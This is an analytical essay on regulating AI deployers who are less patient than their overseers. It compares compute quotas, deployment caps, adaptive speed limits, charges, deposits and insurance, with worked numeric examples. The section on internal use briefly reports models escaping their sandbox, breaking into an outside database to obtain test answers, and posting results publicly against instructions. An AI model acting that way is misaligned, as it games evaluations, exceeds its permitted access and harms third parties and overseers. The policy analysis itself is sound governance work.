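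An overseer could shrink the quota each year to keep use at 0.24, but it would have to guess how fast efficiency will grow. Tadepalli's range for that growth is about 1.5 to 7.5 times a year. Suppose the overseer divides the quota by 2.5 after a year. If efficiency grew only 1.5 times, use falls to 0.14 and the overseer's net value is 0.024, not much below the best possible 0.029. If efficiency grew 7.5 times, the quota no longer binds, the deployer uses 0.60 and the overseer's net value is −0.036. In this example, shrinking the quota too fast is much safer than shrinking it too slowly.

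Revising the quota often would help more than making a better guess. If efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and the overseer resets the quota every quarter, use rises only from 0.24 to 0.30 before each reset, and net value never falls below 0.027.

The quota gives the deployer a reason to look for efficiency gains. Under a quota of 0.24, doubling efficiency is worth 0.058 per period to the deployer. If the improvement takes effect next period and lasts indefinitely, a deployer with a discount factor of 0.5 would give up at most 0.058 today to get it. A deployer with a discount factor of 0.95 that bears half the harm would give up as much as 1.19, about 20 times more. Impatience therefore weakens this response to a quota, but it offers less protection than these figures would lead one to expect, because an impatient deployer can copy other people's methods. Hyperdimensional's *Compute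 Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, notes that researchers publish many such improvements for free.

AI systems that do AI research could speed this up even with compute fixed. Tadepalli models whether progress would keep accelerating at a lab with a constant amount of compute and a constant number of researchers. Sustained acceleration requires each doubling of total research effort to yield more than one doubling of efficiency. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. A second condition concerns how quickly AI takes over the tasks that only people can do now, and the central estimate meets it by a wide margin. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

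If they do hold, a fixed quota would loosen at an increasing rate. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and a quota might slow progress by making experiments scarce. The overseer therefore has a reason to include a lab's internal research in the quota, even if it is mainly concerned with how customers use the system.

### Moving compute between tasks

A quota on total compute lets the deployer divide that compute among training new models, using its models internally and serving customers. Suppose serving customers brings a benefit now, training brings one next period, and each benefit is the logarithm of the compute used for it. A deployer with a discount factor of 0.95 would then give customers 51 percent of its compute, while one with a factor of 0.5 would give them 67 percent. The more short-sighted deployer would also give less compute to long-run safety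 research, because those benefits come later too.

Whether this shift is harmful depends on which risk is larger, because impatience increases the risk from widespread use of today's model but may delay the risk from the next, more powerful one. A race could reverse the shift, since a company that expects to lose customers to a better rival model may protect training first. Public spending totals, such as Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic, combine all three uses, so they don't show which is happening.

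A quota on training alone would create a different problem, because the deployer could move work into whatever the quota doesn't count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only the main training run when regulators decide which models to examine. Later refinement usually takes about 1 percent as much compute, and many different developers may do it. But they also cite evidence that improvements made after the main run can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Leaving out these later improvements may be acceptable in a rule that only triggers an inspection, but it would create a loophole in a quota.

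*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project, including failed attempts and the creation of training data. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported direct development cost of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 had partly learned from. Under a quota with the same gap, a deployer could train a large "teacher" model and count only the smaller one that learned from it.

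The same proposal exempts work done solely to reduce risks to society, provided that the developer justifies the exemption in a report that auditors can check. Without an exemption, safety testing has to compete with paying customers for compute, and an impatient deployer will probably cut the testing. But the exemption also gives the deployer an incentive to describe ordinary research as safety research. A required split of compute is hard to enforce for the same reason.

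### Is compute worth counting?

The main argument for regulating compute is that it is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator can estimate training compute before a model exists and check the estimate with the company that supplies the computers, without learning how the model works. Estimates of risk are harder to make and often come too late. Training compute also tends to rise with a model's abilities, so a developer that cuts it to avoid a rule will usually end up with a weaker model.

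Compute is also physical. Barnett observes that a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide, but running the finished model may take only a few. An overseer that wants to limit a large company's commercial use can ignore a few hidden chips, because they can't serve millions of customers. Hidden chips matter a lot, though, if a single copy of the model could do serious harm.

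Hyperdimensional argues that compute is a poor target because companies already want to use less of it. Banks want to grow even if growth brings stricter rules, but compute is a cost, and regulation gives developers one more reason to reduce it. The article cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after its release, with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). As efficiency improves, a compute limit would either stay fixed and cover more and more ordinary developers, or rise with the largest companies while smaller ones reached the same abilities below it.

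Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency gains are gradual and not a way of evading the rules. This is a reasonable defence of a threshold for choosing which models regulators examine. It is less convincing for a quota, since a gain of 2.5 times a year can undo the quota in the running example within a year, whether or not anyone intends to evade it. They also say that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a company must take, because it is a crude proxy for risk. A compute quota lets compute alone determine them, so their argument is a stronger case for measuring compute than for capping it.

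### How metering could work

A meter would start with a register of chips. The regime Barnett describes would track new chips from the factory and let only monitored data centres receive them. Smuggled chips and military sites would be the hardest to cover. The meter would multiply each registered chip's speed by its running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Reaching that level would take about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed for ten weeks.

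Chips rarely run at full speed, so to measure compute use the overseer would need usage logs or a simpler rule, such as counting each chip as running at its maximum speed whenever it is switched on. That rule would be easy to check, but it would reward the deployer for keeping every chip busy.

The overseer could then keep an account for each deployer, like a carbon registry, with entries for new allowances, use, savings and debts. The account also needs an entry for compute bought indirectly. When a developer pays to use another company's model, it may not know how many operations its requests required, so Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on the price. They also recommend a separate limit on cost. A developer can save compute by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with a model, and the overseer couldn't detect this by measuring compute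 alone.

To separate training from customer use, overseers must look more closely at what the chips are doing, and Barnett warns that companies or governments might find ways to fool the monitors. If overseers stopped trusting the meter, they could demand full access to every computing job. As a last resort, they could have the chips switched off and send inspectors to confirm it, but that would stop the harmless uses too.

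## What does a short-sighted deployer do under a deployment limit?

A deployment limit restricts use directly, so unlike a compute quota, it doesn't loosen as software becomes more efficient. The overseer can cap either the level of use or how fast use grows, depending on how much the overseer already knows about the harm.

In the running example, a level cap of 0.24 holds use where the overseer wants it. If the overseer instead lets use grow by up to 0.24 per period, the short-sighted deployer raises use to 0.24, then 0.48, then 0.60, the level it would have chosen without a rule. The growth cap only postpones the overuse. It makes sense when the overseer expects to learn more about the harm while use is still low.

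Some real limits are level caps that officials raise as they go. Nevada raised Tesla's cap from ten cars to 5,000 in under four weeks. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", so each approval raised the cap a little. *Government control of AI has begun*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, described a similar request to Anthropic about its Mythos model. It noted that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a deployment and no set thresholds for doing so. Officials could adjust these limits as news came in, but the companies could not know which news would lead to a change.

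### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

An overseer can learn about harm by waiting while researchers run tests and incidents come to light elsewhere. It can also learn by letting use of the AI grow and watching what happens.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models learning by waiting. Each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that switch can't switch back. Society learns about the risk over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, and the longer it goes without a disaster, the safer the technology seems. Under reasonable conditions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once society is fairly sure it is safe. Faster improvement in the technology may even justify slower adoption, because the possible damage grows with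 the technology's abilities and a short delay sacrifices little of the long-run gain.

When use is irreversible, a party's patience greatly affects how it values future losses. Suppose a sector gets stuck with a loss that grows by 2 percent a year forever. Under the model's formula, the total discounted loss is 32 times the current yearly loss for a party with an annual discount factor of 0.95, but only 1.5 times for one with a factor of 0.5. This suggests that a short-sighted deployer would adopt too early, but that is an inference, because Acemoglu and Lensman give companies and society the same discount rate.

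Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that nobody learns without using the technology. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of full adoption reached. When use is reversible, the best first step is all or nothing. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and damage of 3 if the technology is harmful. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 33 percent. The chance to learn raises this threshold to 49 percent for a party with a discount factor of 0.95, but only to 43 percent for one with a factor of 0.5. (These figures come from Gans's payoff formula, because the January 2024 draft has a sign error in the threshold itself.)

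In Gans's model, the damage from experimenting comes at once and the benefit of what is learned comes later, so a short-sighted party can experiment too little. When the benefit comes first and the harm later, as in the running example, impatience tends to cause too much experimentation instead.

In Gans's model, if use is irreversible and the probability of harm is 33 percent, the best first step is half of full adoption, whatever the discount factor. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, also find that gradual investment can be best when a larger scale speeds up learning. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) treats a pilot as a third choice besides deploying and waiting. A pilot costs money but teaches a company how AI works in its own organisation, while waiting only preserves the option to deploy later.

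### Irreversible use in the running example

Suppose the harm per unit is either 0 or 1.6, with equal chance, so it still averages 0.8. The deployer uses the system for two periods and can't use it less in the second than in the first. Both parties learn the actual harm per unit after the first period, however much the deployer has used the system.

If the system proves harmless, both parties want use of 1 in the second period, so the size of the first step makes no difference by then. If it proves harmful, the overseer counts 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52 of harm per unit. No unit of use is worth that much, but the first period's use continues anyway. For the overseer, the value of a little more use in the first period is

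(1 − x − 0.76) + 0.95 × 0.5 × (1 − x − 1.52) = −0.007 − 1.475x.

This is negative for any x, so the overseer's preferred first step falls from 0.24 to 0. It is a close call, since slightly lower harm would make a very small start worthwhile. For the deployer, the same sum is

(1 − x − 0.40) + 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − x − 0.80) = 0.65 − 1.25x,

which reaches zero at x = 0.52. The deployer's first step falls only from 0.60 to 0.52, because it gives the second period half weight and would want use of 0.20 even from a system that it knew to be harmful. Overuse in the first period rises from 0.36 to 0.52.

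| Rule | First period | Second period, if harmless | Second period, if harmful | Net value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.52 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.034 |
| Level cap of 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.056 |
| Growth cap of 0.24 per period | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.129 |
| Cap that changes with the news | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.238 |

The growth cap now does better than the level cap. It lets use expand after good news, and after bad news the deployer does not want to raise use above 0.24. The best rule allows no use until the news arrives, then removes the limit if the news is good and otherwise keeps the ban.

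If learning required use, the overseer would want a pilot. Suppose use of 0.05 is enough to reveal the harm. Starting with a pilot of that size is worth 0.235 to the overseer, while waiting without a pilot is worth 0.027. The deployer would still start at 0.52, more than ten times the use needed to reveal the harm.

Some AI use can be reversed. Gold reports that Anthropic pulled its Mythos and Fable models after the US government issued an export control order. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

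### When only the deployer learns

The table assumes that the overseer sees news as soon as the deployer does. But the deployer may learn privately, and the overseer may not know how much there is to learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) prove that a hard quota with a fixed participation fee maximizes the overseer's worst-case value over everything the deployer might learn.

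Suppose the overseer in the running example gets no news. If it bans use in the first period and then lifts every limit, a deployer that has learned the truth goes to 1 or stops at 0.20, which is worth 0.179 to the overseer. A deployer that has learned nothing goes to 0.60, which is worth −0.034 to the overseer. A cap of 0.24 in both periods gives the overseer 0.056 in either case.

The proof begins with a deployer that learns nothing. The overseer can't do better against it than the best quota and fee given the overseer's initial beliefs, so no rule can guarantee more. The proof then shows that private learning never hurts the overseer under the quota. If the deployer stops early, it has had bad news, and the overseer is better off for the stop because it wants no more use than the deployer at any given belief. If the deployer has had good news, it still stops at the quota, however optimistic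 it becomes. The fee doesn't rise with use, because a charge on each extra unit could make the deployer stop when the overseer would prefer it to continue.

Without a quota, the worst case is a deployer that learns only from bad news. As long as no disaster happens, it grows just confident enough to continue when the overseer, with the same information, would stop. The overseer's losses can then grow without limit, even if the deployer pays a charge proportional to use.

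The best quota depends on how much the overseer values the revenue from the fee. In the one-period example, if the overseer values revenue as much as avoided harm, the best quota is 0.42, which maximizes the two parties' combined net gain. The fee is then 0.164, the deployer's entire expected gain. If the overseer doesn't value revenue, the best quota is again 0.24.

Apart from some regularity conditions, Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem requires only that the deployer wants at least as much use as the overseer at every belief. A short-sighted deployer meets that condition. When the expected harm is h per unit, it chooses 1 − 0.5h and the overseer chooses 1 − 0.95h. The guarantee should therefore cover a horizon gap, although this is an inference, since impatience isn't among the paper's examples of disagreement.

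### The adaptive speed limit

The main version of the 2024 model leaves out calendar time, and the deployer learns only by scaling up. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo add learning by waiting. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and in each period the deployer chooses a deployment level that can't be lower than the last. Its knowledge depends on the level it has reached and on the date, and it always knows at least as much as the overseer. If the overseer's payoff in a period is v, the deployer's is g(v), where g is an increasing function that curves upward, so the deployer weighs large losses less or large gains more than the overseer does.

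The adaptive speed limit is the moving cap from the first section, set at the level the overseer would choose itself, given the public news so far. In the running example, the limit is 0 in the first period, then 1 after good news and 0 after bad news.

No rule gives a better guarantee than the cap, whatever the deployer privately learns and however strongly its payoffs curve (Theorem 1). If the deployer has no private information, the overseer could directly choose any path that the deployer takes under a rule, so no rule can guarantee more than direct control. The harder part of the proof is showing that the cap always reaches this bound.

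That is clear for a deployer at the cap. For one below it, Koh and Sanguanmoo first compare a lower level with a higher one in a single period. Because of the way g curves, the overseer's gain from the lower level is at least a fixed multiple of the deployer's. They then work back from the last period to show that the same holds for later payoffs, including the value of the option to stay low if bad news comes. A deployer goes slower only when it gains by doing so, so the overseer gains too. Companies do sometimes hold back by choice. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards.

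An overseer may later want to change a rule that was good at the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, at every later point, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible deployer and better against some. By Theorem 2, with a finite set of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee against both unknown learning and unknown preferences. The overseer therefore doesn't need to commit to it in advance, but still has to enforce it.

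Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that any rule with this guarantee must impose the same cap and let the deployer reach it without a net penalty. The overseer could still pay the deployer to expand deployment, but when the time came it would want to cancel the payment, because a deployer with private bad news would then stop sooner. A plain cap avoids this problem because it involves no payment. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this argument backward from the last period until only the plain cap remains.

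Both theorems also hold if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe and doing so is harder at a larger scale. The overseer then includes the value of that time when it sets the cap.

### If the deployer is less patient than the overseer

Since both parties share one discount factor, neither theorem covers a horizon gap, and what follows is an inference from Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof.

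The single-period comparison involves no discounting, so a horizon gap doesn't affect it. For later periods, let G be the deployer's gain this period from staying below the cap, and F the gain in its position from next period on. G may be negative, but F can't be, because the deployer can raise its level next period but can't lower it. A deployer with a discount factor of 0.5 stays below the cap only if G + 0.5F is at least zero. Since F isn't negative, G + 0.95F is then also at least zero, and the overseer's gain is at least a fixed multiple of that sum. The guarantee in Theorem 1 therefore plausibly still holds when the deployer is consistently more impatient than the overseer.

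The argument may fail if the deployer is more patient than the overseer. With the discount factors reversed, G + 0.95F can be positive while G + 0.5F is negative. In that case, the deployer would hold back to protect options that a short-sighted overseer, such as an official facing an election, hardly values. The argument also doesn't cover present bias, because F is calculated on the assumption that the deployer will carry out its own plan.

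In the running example, harm arrives one period after use, so impatience changes how the deployer values use today, and its payoff no longer has the form g(v). If the system is harmful, for instance, the deployer still gains from a little use while the overseer loses. The single-period comparison still holds because both parties count the same benefit and the overseer counts more harm per unit. So whenever the deployer gains from using less, the overseer gains at least as much.

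Theorem 2 is less certain to hold when the deployer is short-sighted. Its proof eliminates other rules by testing them against particular deployers, including some whose preferences are a scaled-down copy of the overseer's. An overseer that knew its deployer was impatient could leave those deployers out, and some other rule might then pass. But payments over several periods that cancel out for one discount factor don't cancel out for another, which is a reason to prefer a cap without payments.

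The first section raised the worry that an impatient company might skip a costly trial. This can't happen in the model, because the deployer learns just as much from a given level of use if it waits until next period to reach it. But many real trials take time. Suppose the overseer allows only a small trial in the first period. If the deployer runs it, the second-period cap is 1 or 0, depending on the result. If it doesn't, the cap is 0.24. The trial is worth 0.210 to the overseer but only 0.067 to the deployer, so the deployer would skip a trial that cost it 0.1. A cap can't make the deployer run the trial. Refusing all use without a trial would help, because the deployer would then be willing to run one that cost it up to 0.125.

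### Cutting what the limit doesn't cover

A deployer can also obey a deployment limit and economise on safety. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on cybersecurity, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d,

where θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well prepared the organisation is to use it, and λ sets the size of the loss from a breach. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach through the AI systems. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in and increases the damage if they succeed.

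When λθ is above 1, the company does best to spend √(λθ) − 1 on defence for each unit of deployment. If a regulator halves deployment, the company halves its defence spending too, so the limit reduces the damage from a breach but leaves the chance of one at 1/√(λθ).

This matters when breaches also harm outsiders, because the company then spends too little on defence. In an illustrative example for financial services, Choi sets θ and μ at 2 and λ at 1.25, and assumes that outsiders lose as much as the company does. The table combines Choi's results with values calculated from the model's formulas.

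| Who decides | Deployment | Defence per unit | Chance of a breach | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sets both | 1.84 | 0.58 | 63% | −1.22 |
| Regulator sets deployment only | 0.26 | 0.58 | 63% | 0.03 |
| Regulator sets both | 0.53 | 1.24 | 45% | 0.14 |

A regulator that controls only deployment has to set the limit about half as high as one that also controls defence, and it gets less than a quarter of the value. Choi concludes that deployment limits are a second-best response for regulators that can't improve companies' defences directly. These numbers only illustrate the model. Choi scaled λ to average breach costs in each industry and assumed the outsiders' share of the loss.

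The model has no horizon gap, but one is easy to add by assuming that the deployer pays for defence now and the harm from breaches comes later. A deployer with a discount factor of 0.5 then counts a breach at 53 percent of the overseer's figure, as if outsiders bore the other 47 percent. If the deployer values its own losses as before, the best limit is 0.41 when the overseer controls only deployment and 0.64 when it controls defence too. An impatient deployer underspends on any protection that costs money today, so a deployment limit has to be stricter to compensate.

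A fixed limit can also stop restraining the company at some levels of capability. With Choi's figures for healthcare, where breaches are most expensive, the company's preferred deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, because more capable systems get wider access and a breach does more damage. It then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. A limit of 1.2 would therefore restrain the company at low capability, have no effect at intermediate levels, and restrain it again at high capability.

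### What to count

In Choi's model, deployment is a single number. A real limit needs a unit, and the deployer can expand deployment in any way that the unit doesn't measure.

Customers are the easiest to count, and the White House's arrangement with OpenAI counted them. But one customer may be a small firm or a bank with thousands of employees. If each approved customer does two and a half times as much with the system as expected, a cap meant to hold use at 0.24 allows 0.60. A short-sighted deployer has a strong reason to encourage heavier use because it brings in revenue immediately. A customer might also build the system into its own product and serve many more people, unless its contract forbids that.

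Counting tasks or hours of operation would close part of this gap, and the deployer probably already has the records for billing. But answering a question and running a software project for a day might each count as one task, so a cap on tasks would encourage the deployer to bundle small tasks into large ones.

Autonomy may be closer to the source of the harm. Choi uses the term "authority exposure" for an AI system's access to data, its reach across a company's work and its right to act without asking. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, and only 22 percent applied access controls consistently. Choi also notes that no dataset records how much authority organisations give to AI systems of different capability. An overseer that wanted to cap autonomy would first have to collect that information.

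*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Powerful systems combine several models with other software, and their risks also depend on the computing power that runs them, so a rule about one model can soon become outdated. Regulating developers makes it easier to decide which companies a law covers, but a deployment limit on those companies would still need a unit for measuring deployment.

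### Use inside the company

A cap on customers doesn't cover internal deployment, where a company uses a system only within its own organisation. This is now a large part of AI use. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold over six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

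A limit on the compute used to serve customers could push even more compute into internal use. In the earlier example of dividing compute between customers and training, an impatient deployer (discount factor 0.5) gave customers 67 percent, and a patient one (0.95) gave them 51 percent. If a limit holds customers to 24 percent and the deployers can't rent out the spare chips, both put 76 percent into training. The impatient deployer's training share rises by 43 percentage points and the patient one's by 27. The limit could therefore speed up work on the next model most at the companies that would otherwise have put the smallest share of compute into training.

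Internal use can do harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under internal testing, including an unreleased one, had escaped their isolated environment. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, to get the answers to a test. Employees may also use versions without the public product's safeguards, and may let those versions access the company's code and start training runs.

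*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules, as of January 2026, treat internal use. A proposed US federal law defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could avoid its enforcement provisions by keeping a system in-house. The EU's AI Act exempts research before a product reaches the market, but its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use, so the boundary between research and service is unclear. Laws in California and New York mention models a developer uses "extensively" in-house but don't define the word. A deployment limit based on any of these definitions would have the same gaps, and a deployer could describe much of its everyday internal use as research.

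The systems also change faster inside a company. Customers want stable versions, so public products tend to change at distinct releases, which give an overseer a natural time to check them. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to other tools without a release. A limit that applies to each new version would therefore rarely take effect.

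An adaptive limit depends on news, and internal use produces little of it. Kwon and Casper contrast internal use with public products, which users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors examine. California's law requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use about every three months, but Transformer found that the reports are private and have no minimum content. OpenAI pulled back one internal model after it ignored instructions and posted test results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. At least ten weeks passed before the company told the public. An overseer that relied on public news would have left its limit unchanged during that time.

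To include internal use in a limit, the overseer would need a measure that keeps rising as use grows. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure, because a share of 80 percent can rise only to 100 percent, even if the company uses AI ten times as much. The computing power used for internal work has no such ceiling, but checking it requires the same close monitoring of chips as separating training from customer use.

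## Can a charge or penalty replace a cap?

A charge can replace a cap if it is due early enough and the overseer knows roughly how the deployer will respond. In the running example, a charge of 0.36 per unit, due at the time of use, cuts use from 0.60 to 0.24. If the same charge is due one period later, the deployer counts it as only 0.18 and uses 0.42. The late charge has to be 0.72 to cut use to 0.24.

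### When the bill arrives

In the table, the short-sighted deployers have a discount factor of 0.5 and the patient one has 0.95. Each extra period of delay halves the weight a short-sighted deployer gives to the payment, so the overseer must double the charge. The table also covers companies that bear none of the harm unless the law makes them pay for it.

| When payment is due | Charge on a short-sighted deployer that already bears the harm | Liability for a short-sighted deployer that otherwise bears no harm | Liability for a patient deployer that otherwise bears no harm |
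|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of use | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One period later | 0.72 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| Two periods later | 1.44 | 3.04 | 0.84 |
| Three periods later | 2.88 | 6.08 | 0.89 |

The last column is the harm of 0.80, adjusted for ordinary interest, so full compensation is enough to restrain a patient company even if the payment comes late. A short-sighted company that expects to pay 0.84 after two periods counts it as 0.21 and chooses a use of 0.79. To bring that use down to 0.24, a court would have to award almost four times the harm.

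Fines for breaking a cap have the same weakness. Going from 0.24 back to 0.60 gains the deployer 0.065. Suppose inspectors catch half of all breaches and the fine is due two periods later. The fine then has to be at least 0.52 to deter a deployer with a discount factor of 0.5, but only 0.14 to deter one with a factor of 0.95 and the same gain. The law may not allow the larger fine. Either collecting it one period sooner or catching every breach would halve the amount needed.

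An overseer that wants revenue would gain by taking payment a period late, if it could be sure of collecting. At a use of 0.24, the deployer is indifferent between paying 0.086 now and 0.173 next period, while the overseer values the later payment at 0.164 today. But suppose the company has a 30 percent chance of failing before next period, and its managers don't care what happens after a failure. Their weight on next period then falls from 0.5 to 0.35, so the immediate charge has to rise from 0.36 to 0.48, and the late one from 0.72 to 1.37.

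### Deposits, bonds and insurance

An overseer can bring the cost forward by asking for a deposit. Suppose the deployer pays 0.76 for each unit of use and gets 0.80 back next period, which is the deposit plus interest at the overseer's rate. The short-sighted deployer values the refund at 0.40, so the deposit costs it 0.36 per unit, exactly the charge it needs. The deposit costs nothing to a deployer as patient as the overseer.

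A deployer can be required to post a bond that it forfeits if it breaks a rule. When deciding whether to break the rule, the deployer weighs an immediate gain against a refund it would otherwise receive later. Losing the bond therefore deters it no more than a fine of the same size due on the date of the refund. The advantage of a bond is that the overseer already holds the money and can keep it even if the deployer goes bankrupt.

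Compulsory insurance can bring costs forward too. If an insurer covers the harm of 0.80 and charges 0.76 per unit at the time of use, the deployer chooses a use level of 0.24. The deployer values this cover at only 0.40, so it wouldn't buy it voluntarily. The premium has to rise with use, so the insurer must be able to measure use.

The insurer also has to be patient, because one as short-sighted as the deployer would sell the cover for 0.40 and might be unable to pay the claims. No insurer can cover a catastrophe whose losses exceed its capital.

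### When the overseer is unsure about demand

The charge and the cap produce the same use if the overseer knows everything. Weitzman worked out which does better when it doesn't. In his model, a planner wants a producer to supply something useful, such as clean air, but is unsure what it will cost. The planner can name a quantity that the producer must supply, or a price at which the producer supplies as much as it likes. The expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

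Δ = σ²/(2C″) + σ²B″/(2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the cost of one more unit, and C″ is how fast that cost rises with output. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes with output, which is negative when the benefit falls. Under a price, the producer can adjust output to its actual costs, supplying more when they are low. The term σ²/(2C″) is the saving from this flexibility, and the other term is the loss from letting output vary. The price is better when the cost of one more unit rises faster with output than the benefit falls, so that C″ + B″ is positive.

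In the AI example, the overseer wants restraint, and the cost of restraint is the use that the deployer gives up. Each further unit of restraint costs 1 more than the last, so C″ = 1. Each unit prevents the same amount of harm, so B″ = 0. The formula reduces to σ²/2, which always favours the charge.

Suppose each unit of use is worth 0.2 more or 0.2 less than expected, with equal chance. The overseer wants use of 0.44 when demand is high and 0.04 when it is low. With the charge of 0.36, the deployer chooses these amounts. Under the cap, it uses 0.24 either way. The overseer's average net value is 0.049 with the charge and 0.029 with the cap, a difference of σ²/2 = 0.04/2 = 0.02.

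The cap does better if harm accelerates as use grows. If the deployer bears none of the harm, the charge has to be 0.76. Suppose the overseer's discounted harm from one more unit is 0.76 at a use of 0.24 and rises by 2 for each further unit of use. The overseer now wants a use of 0.31 when demand is high and 0.17 when it is low. The charge still produces 0.44 and 0.04, which are further from these targets than the cap's steady 0.24, so the cap does better by 0.02.

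Weitzman's example of such a curve is a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. AI use might have a similar threshold, such as the point where incidents begin to outnumber the people who can respond to them. Weitzman also points out that a price can go disastrously wrong in more situations than a quantity can. In a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, a planner who only sets a price for flights may get far too few aircraft.

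Uncertainty about the harm itself doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes both instruments worse by the same amount. It does affect the choice if harm and demand move together, because under the charge the deployer would then use the system most when it was most dangerous. Harm and demand seem likely to move together for AI, since a more capable system may be both more useful and more dangerous. If demand moves up or down by 0.2 and the discounted harm per unit moves by more than 0.1 in the same direction, the cap is better even when harm doesn't accelerate with use. This again assumes that the deployer bears none of the harm.

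The case for a charge over a cap is stronger with several deployers, because under a charge those with the most valuable uses expand and the others cut back. In the example of accelerating harm, a charge outperforms a cap once there are three or more deployers of equal size whose demand varies independently. A cap could produce the same shift towards the most valuable uses if deployers could trade their quotas.

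In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) finds that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity does better on average than quotas that firms can save or borrow across periods, even in a model where firms know their costs two periods ahead of the regulator. In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) finds that the slope test still works for a jurisdiction that regulates alongside others, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

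When the overseer is a head office, it could charge its divisions for AI use. But Weitzman observed that companies almost never run themselves this way. Ford and General Motors tried internal prices in the 1960s and went back to ordinary planning.

### When the overseer doesn't know the deployer's horizon

Weitzman's producer has no discount factor, and whatever raises its costs also raises society's. An unknown horizon, by contrast, changes what the deployer does without changing what the overseer wants. Suppose the deployer's discount factor is between 0.3 and 0.7. With the immediate charge of 0.36, its use ranges from 0.40 at a factor of 0.3 to 0.08 at 0.7. At either extreme, the overseer's net value falls from 0.029 to 0.016. A cap keeps use at 0.24 across this range, because even the most patient of these deployers would otherwise use 0.44.

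A late charge makes the problem worse because the deployer discounts the charge as well as the harm. If a charge of 0.72 is due next period, use ranges from 0.54 down to zero.

Under the deposit, a deployer with discount factor δ counts the harm as 0.8δ per unit and the deposit as 0.76 − 0.8δ. These always add up to 0.76, so it chooses 0.24 whatever its horizon. Prepaid insurance has the same effect because it replaces the later harm with a payment up front, which the deployer can't discount.

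An overseer will usually be unsure about both demand and the horizon. In the next table, demand is 0.2 higher or lower than expected, the discount factor is 0.3 or 0.7, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Rule | Average net value to the overseer |
|---|---|
| Cap of 0.24 | 0.029 |
| Charge of 0.36 at the time of use | 0.039 |
| Charge of 0.36 plus a cap of 0.44 | 0.042 |
| Deposit of 0.76, returned as 0.80 next period | 0.049 |

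The charge does better than the cap here because the range of demand matters slightly more than the range of horizons. If demand were nearly certain, the cap would do better. Adding a loose cap to the charge helps because it stops the most short-sighted deployer from going too far when demand is high. Weitzman notes that the best combination can't do worse than a price or a quantity alone, since each is a special case of a combination.

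The deposit looks ideal only if the overseer knows the harm per unit and the deployer bears all of that harm. If the deployer bears none of it, the refund would undo most of the deterrent, so the overseer should keep the 0.76.

### Two decisions, two instruments

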